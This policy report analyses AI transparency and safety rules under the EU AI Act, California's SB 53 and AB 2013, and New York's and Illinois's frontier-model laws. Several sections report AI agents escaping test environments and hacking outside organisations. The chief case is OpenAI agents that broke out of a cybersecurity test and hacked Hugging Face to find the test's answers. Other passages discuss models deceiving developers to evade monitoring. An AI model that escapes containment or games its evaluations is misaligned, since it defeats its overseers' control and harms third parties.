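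Afterwards, the developer has to update the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip a six-monthly update if, for instance, the model has not changed.

### Outside evaluators and public summaries

Under the Code, independent evaluators should test a model with systemic risk before release, in addition to the developer's own staff. The evaluators need suitable access, information and time. The Code recommends at least 20 business days as adequate for most risks and methods. METR had half that time to test Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but a shorter test does not by itself break the Code.

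A developer can avoid external evaluation by showing that its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or by showing that it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could become less common if evaluation capacity grows. In July, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, announced a call to expand the EU's own evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She aimed to have it working by 2027.

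The publication requirements are the weakest part of the chapter. Developers have to publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Developers make the first judgement about what is necessary, so they are nearly as free as they were under the voluntary promises. When a developer publishes a long system card in Europe, it therefore still does so more out of habit than because of EU law.

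The table shows who receives each document. The last two rows apply to developers that follow the Code.

| Document | Models covered | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All general-purpose models | AI Office, on request; national authorities through it |
| Information for integration | All general-purpose models | Downstream providers |
| Copyright policy | All general-purpose models | Nobody automatically; the AI Office can ask for it |
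| Summary of training data | All general-purpose models | The public |
| Notification | Models with systemic risk | AI Office |
| Safety framework | Models with systemic risk | AI Office; the public in summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | Models with systemic risk | AI Office; the public in summary, where necessary |

Developers send the confidential documents through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

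### Who signed, and what the others must show

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on August 1, 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code was too restrictive and that Europe was heading down the wrong path. xAI signed only one of the three chapters, Safety and Security, and objected particularly to the copyright provisions. According to TechInformed, the list included no Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

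The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which it says makes the process more predictable and reduces paperwork. It can also consider their commitments when setting a fine. But following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI. Under Articles 53 and 55, a developer that does not follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

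This makes the Code less voluntary than it looks. A company that rejects a measure must still explain what it does instead, and its approach will be compared with the Code. It does gain some freedom over form. For example, a non-signatory has not promised to deliver a Model Report on the day of release, but it must still have assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks. European technical standards are due to take over part of the Code's role eventually, and a developer that meets them will be legally presumed to comply.

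### What the Commission can do after release

In her July remarks, Virkkunen said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they enter the EU market. Developers are responsible for this evaluation. They do not have to wait for the AI Office to read the Model Report before releasing a model, and under the Code they decide whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission's influence comes from the action it can take if it disagrees with their decision.

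The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and plans to use formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. The AI Office held such dialogues during the year before enforcement began.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer must provide, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for their answers.

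If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also use these evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The developer has to provide access through an API or further means, such as source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to comply with its duties or, after an evaluation has raised serious concerns, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The developer may offer commitments before the Commission takes any of these steps, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission can make those commitments binding.

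Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the fine can be as a share of its turnover. The Commission can fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing access, as well as for breaking the underlying rules (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The digital omnibus, an EU law that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, left these powers in place.

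### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU. The date is consistent with an interview published on August 26, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on September 1, which some reports give as the date they were sent.

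More than 30 companies received an information request. The Commission did not name them, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Such a request is a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

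Copyright was the more common subject. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which carried the Virkkunen interview, reported that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions. Until then, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none.

Some developers of the most advanced models also had to tell the Commission how they protected their models against theft by people or by an AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Not all companies already in close dialogue with the AI Office received a request, so the list of recipients doesn't show which developers are riskiest.

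Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but found them more complicated than the title suggests. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can fine it for that only after sending a second, stronger request, but a false answer to the first request is already risky.

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents at the two companies in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

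Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since some of the agents had escaped from test environments. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's development. If the narrower reading prevails, the AI Office could struggle to demand information about a model before its release, when that information would be most useful.

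### The dispute over burden and checking

Meta's and xAI's objections are partly about cost and partly about legal authority. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Article 55 does not mention a Model Report, an interim report or a 20-day evaluation, but a duty to assess risks with state-of-the-art methods would mean little if the developer could not show anyone how it had done so.

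The amount of extra work also depends on what a company already does. Anthropic, whose card runs to more than 200 pages, has done most of the work that a Model Report requires. A developer that tests little has more to do, but the Act is meant to bring about that testing. I take the complaint about the training-data summary even less seriously, since so many developers handed in very little and faced no formal request for a year.

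The AI Office may not have enough staff to check what it receives. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in Agence Europe. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. By October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

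The number of documents is probably manageable. In May, Epoch AI counted around eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP, and even if the true number is several times higher, 40 people can read that many reports. Testing the reports' claims takes much more work. An official who doubts a biology result needs access to the model, specialists who can repeat the experiment and enough time, and the developer may have replaced the model before they finish. The Office has started to get help with testing. It appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10, Cornelißen reports, though both models were already in use.

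Because Model Reports are confidential, the AI Office's own capacity matters more. Journalists could see that training-data summaries were thin or missing because the Act makes those summaries public, but only the Office can notice an equally thin Model Report.

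## California: a public report with each release

California makes developers publish information about a model's risks that mostly goes to officials in confidence in the EU. Since January 1, 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required a public report with each new frontier model. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A separate law, AB 2013, covers training data and applies to many more companies.

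### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to undergo a third-party safety audit every year, maintain a kill switch and determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

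Newsom then asked experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with "trust but verify" as its guiding principle. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around their recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

The final law contains neither the audits nor the kill switch. A large developer only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, even if it uses them very little. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. Illinois later included a yearly audit in its own version.

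### Two tiers of developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes computing that the developer still intends to use, so a company can fall under the law on the first day of a large training run. A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

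The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up that earns $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 remains in the lower tier until the end of 2027. A new laboratory owned by a rich company starts in the upper tier. A business that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model probably belongs to neither tier, since the definition refers to the computing the developer itself has used or intends to use.

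The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every frontier developer to publish seven basic facts in its transparency report, and requires only large ones to add four summaries about risk. The statute is explicit on this point, although summaries of the law disagree about how much of the report smaller developers must include.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
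|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about following its framework | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

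The penalty provision applies only to large developers. A smaller company that releases a frontier model without publishing a report therefore breaks the law but risks no fine under it. The attorney general might still be able to sue under California's unfair competition law.

### What the report must contain

The seven basic facts are the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer could fit all this on one page, and most of it would appear in ordinary product documentation anyway.

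The four summaries for large developers are more informative. They cover:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework
- what those assessments found
- how far outside evaluators took part
- other steps the developer took to follow the framework for this model

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not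 count as property damage.

Much of a long system card therefore goes beyond what SB 53 requires. For example, the law requires hardly any of the material on harmful requests, model welfare and capabilities in Anthropic's September card. Developers may put the required information in a system card instead of a separate document, so a company that already publishes system cards needs to change little.

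The California Assembly's committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could therefore comply by publishing either a detailed account of its biology tests or a paragraph stating that it ran some and found the risk acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for sample inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though only officials see them.

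The developer also does not have to state the model's training compute in the report, although compute decides whether the law applies. If a developer releases a powerful model without a report, an outsider often cannot tell whether it broke the law or used too little compute to be covered, such as 9 × 10^25 operations. The state has not set up a register of covered models.

### When a modified model needs a new report

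A developer must publish the report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define either phrase, so large developers in effect write their own definitions through the criteria in their frameworks. One company could treat any jump in dangerous capabilities as a substantial modification, while another could count only a new round of pre-training.

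Smaller developers do not need a framework, so they have no published definition to follow. What the phrase means for them would become clear only if the state sued one, which is unlikely because there is no penalty.

### The safety framework

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

- following national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them
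- choosing safeguards based on the results
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure inside the company that staff follow the framework
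- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. Failing to comply is a violation with its own penalty, and the attorney general can sue. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework broke a promise made at the Seoul summit or on its own website, and the consequence was bad publicity.

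This approach keeps the flexibility of voluntary publication, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. A commitment to a specific safeguard at a specific capability level becomes a legal duty, while a promise of "appropriate measures" leaves the developer wide discretion.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could therefore loosen a rule and release a model under it before the public learns of the change. But critics would then have a specific justification to challenge, which they often lacked under the voluntary system.

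### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers can redact their reports and frameworks to protect secrets and security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so the description may be vague. No official approves the redactions, but developers must keep unredacted copies, which would serve as evidence if the attorney general later investigated.

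Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. This second rule could apply to press statements as well as formal reports, so a company that falsely denies breaching its framework might commit a further violation. The good-faith exception applies to both rules.

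Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear, for example, whether a report that is 30 days late is one violation or 30. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The largest developers would probably worry more about a public lawsuit than the fine.

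### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers also assess catastrophic risk from models that they use internally, which may be more capable than anything they sell. They send summaries of those assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the online portal for submitting the summaries.

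These summaries are the only regular reports under SB 53 from which officials might learn about a dangerous model before its release. They could also learn of one from a report of a critical safety incident during internal use, or from a whistleblower. Few people will see the summaries, because the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The statute expressly lets the state share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but does not list internal-use summaries.

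In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find such limits on sharing hard to understand. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the expertise to act on it. They also warn that requiring companies to report assessments, without setting minimum requirements for them, gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

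### AB 2013 and training data

AB 2013, signed in September 2024, took effect on the same day as SB 53. It requires anyone who makes a generative AI system or service publicly available to Californians to post documentation about its training data if the system was released or substantially modified on or after January 1, 2022. The developer must do this before each later release or substantial modification. The law's basic definition has no compute or revenue threshold, so it also covers image generators and small language models that are far from the frontier.

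According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve listed topics, including whether the developer used synthetic data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member behind the law, said consumers could use the information to compare competing systems.

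A "high-level" summary can be very short, so it may not help much with comparison. A developer can touch on several of the topics by describing its data as a mix of public web pages, licensed material and synthetic text, without naming any websites. The EU's template, by contrast, requires a list of the domains from which the developer took the most content. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among companies that were working to comply.

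xAI sued to block the law on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argued that AB 2013 would destroy its trade secrets by giving competitors "a roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models. It also claimed violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026, to suspend the law while the case continued. Of xAI's arguments, the one about free speech had the widest consequences. American courts treat a duty to publish as compelled speech, but they are more tolerant when the speech is commercial. An excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, shows that the court saw the disclosures required by AB 2013 as commercial speech because they give people information they need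 to decide whether to use xAI's model or another one.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, took California's side. Its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argued that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can loosen this control. CAIDP expected a decision before the end of 2026. The research group LawAI points out that the ruling may affect other AI transparency laws too. SB 53 might be easier to attack in one respect, since it asks developers for judgements about catastrophic risk as well as facts about a product, but it also leaves them far more choice over what to write.

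### The first complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the launch as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

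The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to the group, the "High" label required safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

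OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the system card had clarified its meaning.

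Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He was not neutral, since Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. But the timing also counts against OpenAI, because it could have amended a rule it found unclear before releasing the model. Instead, it explained its reading in the document that came with the release.

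The case shows that the duty to follow a framework may be hard to enforce. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, then whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger the safeguards, and OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence on that second question. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even so, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a card. A developer with vaguer documents would have been harder to accuse.

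### The Hugging Face attack and the state's response

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, to look for the test's answers. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and others on a more powerful, unreleased model. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on the unreleased model because OpenAI had not deployed it to third parties.

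The attack also did not lead to a mandatory incident report. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to establish before anyone has investigated.

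At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The big developers were publishing frameworks and system cards, but even the legislators who had passed the law could not easily tell whether the companies did what the documents described.

Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November.

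The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 forbids, but the complaint's caption cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

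The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigations. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the attorney general struggled to get basic facts about a well-known attack even with formal legal powers. Checking a disputed sentence in a system card would probably be harder.

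### What the law can and cannot verify

The most detailed guide to implementing SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes the law as an exchange in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules.

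Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's text supports this view, since it does not require an audit or assign any official to read transparency reports or test models.

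Anyone can check whether a report appeared by the release date and contains the required items, and can compare a system card with the framework, as the Midas Project did. But an outsider cannot confirm that the developer ran a test as described, that it reported unfavourable results, or that a redaction was necessary. An employee who assesses the model's risks could tell the attorney general, and SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation.

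The value of an outside evaluation depends on what the developer lets evaluators examine. When METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events in an 18-day period, though the company had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. A developer can set similar limits on evaluations before a release, and SB 53 requires the developer only to summarise how far third parties were involved.

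The Carnegie report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It leaves several basic choices open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. The first official review of the law's definitions is due by January 1, 2027. At least one of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, and another has joined Anthropic.

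### Should California ask for more?

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the think tank Reason Foundation, defends the state's choice to require disclosure instead of imposing technical requirements or approval before release. It argues that this leaves developers room to experiment and bases the rules on demonstrated risks. The law's light reporting burden is a real advantage. A large developer that already publishes a careful system card has little to add, and a smaller one has to disclose seven basic facts.

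OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford, but said the protections might still be necessary.

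The argument that compliance costs protect large developers from smaller competitors is weak against the present law, because its costly duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The argument would matter more if legislators extended monitoring to the smaller tier of developers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks instead that the law requires too little. He described its minimum requirement as basically adopting a voluntary plan of your choice and communicating honestly about it. Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

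Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and Calvin argues that California could have started work on mandatory audits if Newsom had signed the bill. Audits might not have stopped the agents, but auditors with a legal right of access would not have had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could investigate.

California legislators introduced several more AI bills on December 7, 2026. One would place independent safety auditors inside frontier companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which he thinks would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". He also supports SB 27, a much more aggressive bill that would limit the computing power developers can spend on AI research and make them wait before using new models for that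 research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law could block some of these proposals by overriding state rules on model development for three years.

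## New York and Illinois: state filings and independent audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) closely follow California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and almost the same transparency report. Both take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to file a statement with the state, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

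| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on file with the state | No | From January 2027, renewed every two years | From January 2027, renewed every year |
| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

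### The Illinois disclosure statement

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the filing duty was added late, in May amendments that the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and a nonprofit called Secure AI helped shape.

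From January, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, it must identify:

- the developer and every name under which it does business
- its main address and each of its offices in Illinois
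- its major owners
- three contact persons, the first of whom receives officials' questions

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer needs to list only owners of 50 percent or more, and many such companies have no owner that large.

The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Because the statement describes the company rather than a model, a developer could release five models in a year without filing again. Every item the Act lists is about the company, but the Act also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the Agency", which the agency might interpret as permission to ask about models too.

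Large developers also pay for the agency's work under the Act. The agency estimates the year's cost, adds any deficit from earlier years and charges each developer a "pro rata share". The Act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on something like revenue.

After a hearing, the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement or for false information that the developer fails to correct. A full year of penalties would cost $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue. The attorney general might also treat a missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which carries the much larger penalties in the table. Because of a drafting flaw in both this law and New York's, the daily penalty applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines.

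### Registration or licensing?

The Illinois ban on operating without a statement is a form of registration rather than licensing, because the state agency does not decide whether a developer is fit to operate. The Act contains no grounds for refusing a complete statement, no waiting period and no procedure for suspending a developer. A company that gives the correct names and addresses and pays its share may operate, however dangerous its model. The requirement is much lighter than China's, where the authority reviews a filing before public launch.

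The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to decide which models are good or bad. The comparison fits the transparency report better than the filed statement, which gives the public no information about any model.

The filing still has some use. California has no register, but Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed. A company on that list would find it hard to argue later that the law did not apply to it. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether a company missing from the list was below the thresholds or breaking the law.

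### New York's filing and its regulator

New York also requires developers to have a statement on file. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, which brought it closer to California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has a filing rule nearly identical to the one Illinois adopted later. The statement's required contents, the cost-sharing, the daily penalty and the public list are the same, but New York requires developers to renew the statement every two years. Like the Illinois rule, New York's gives officials no power to refuse a statement.

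The statement goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT opened an online portal on November 10 so that large developers could register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office has had little time to prepare. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time appointment only in late September. The attorney general, Letitia James, handles lawsuits over the larger penalties. She announced her own AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

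DIGIT's power to write rules may matter more than the filing. The office can adopt regulations to implement the Act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their safety frameworks. New York could then ask for more information about models without passing another law. Illinois's Act grants no general power of this kind. Spangler reports that Hochul has said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". But the clause on additional requirements covers information, so a rule imposing a technical safeguard would probably need new legislation.

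In New York, DIGIT may also share developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use with other government bodies at its discretion. The California and Illinois laws expressly provide for sharing incident reports but not these summaries, a limit that Arnold and Llerena criticised in California's case. Developers need DIGIT's agreement to send the summaries less often than every three months.

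New York's safety framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, but a large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" them. For example, a developer could describe its approach by writing "We involve outside experts where appropriate," but a detailed account would include which risks the experts examine, at what stage, and what happens if they object to a release.

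Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks required by New York and California identical. They cover the same subjects, but only New York's law includes the words "in detail." Whether those words have any effect will depend on DIGIT's rules and on whether the attorney general challenges a vague framework. If they do, readers outside New York would benefit too, since a developer is unlikely to write a separate, vaguer framework for California.

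### How the Illinois audit will work

New York, California and Illinois all considered requiring independent audits, but only Illinois kept the requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement and then dropped it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

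The Illinois Act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. This requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The framework requirement starts on the same day, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public audit report may not appear until 2029. Developers can release models before an audit, and may have replaced a model by the time an auditor examines how it was released.

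The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not approve the choice. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

Auditors get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can make them read sensitive files on its premises, forbid them to copy or remove anything, and restrict note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for files about weapons tests or security weaknesses, but they could make it hard for an auditor to document a disputed finding. The Act refers only to materials, so it doesn't clearly entitle auditors to test a model themselves.

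The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they have
- the method used and the kinds of information reviewed
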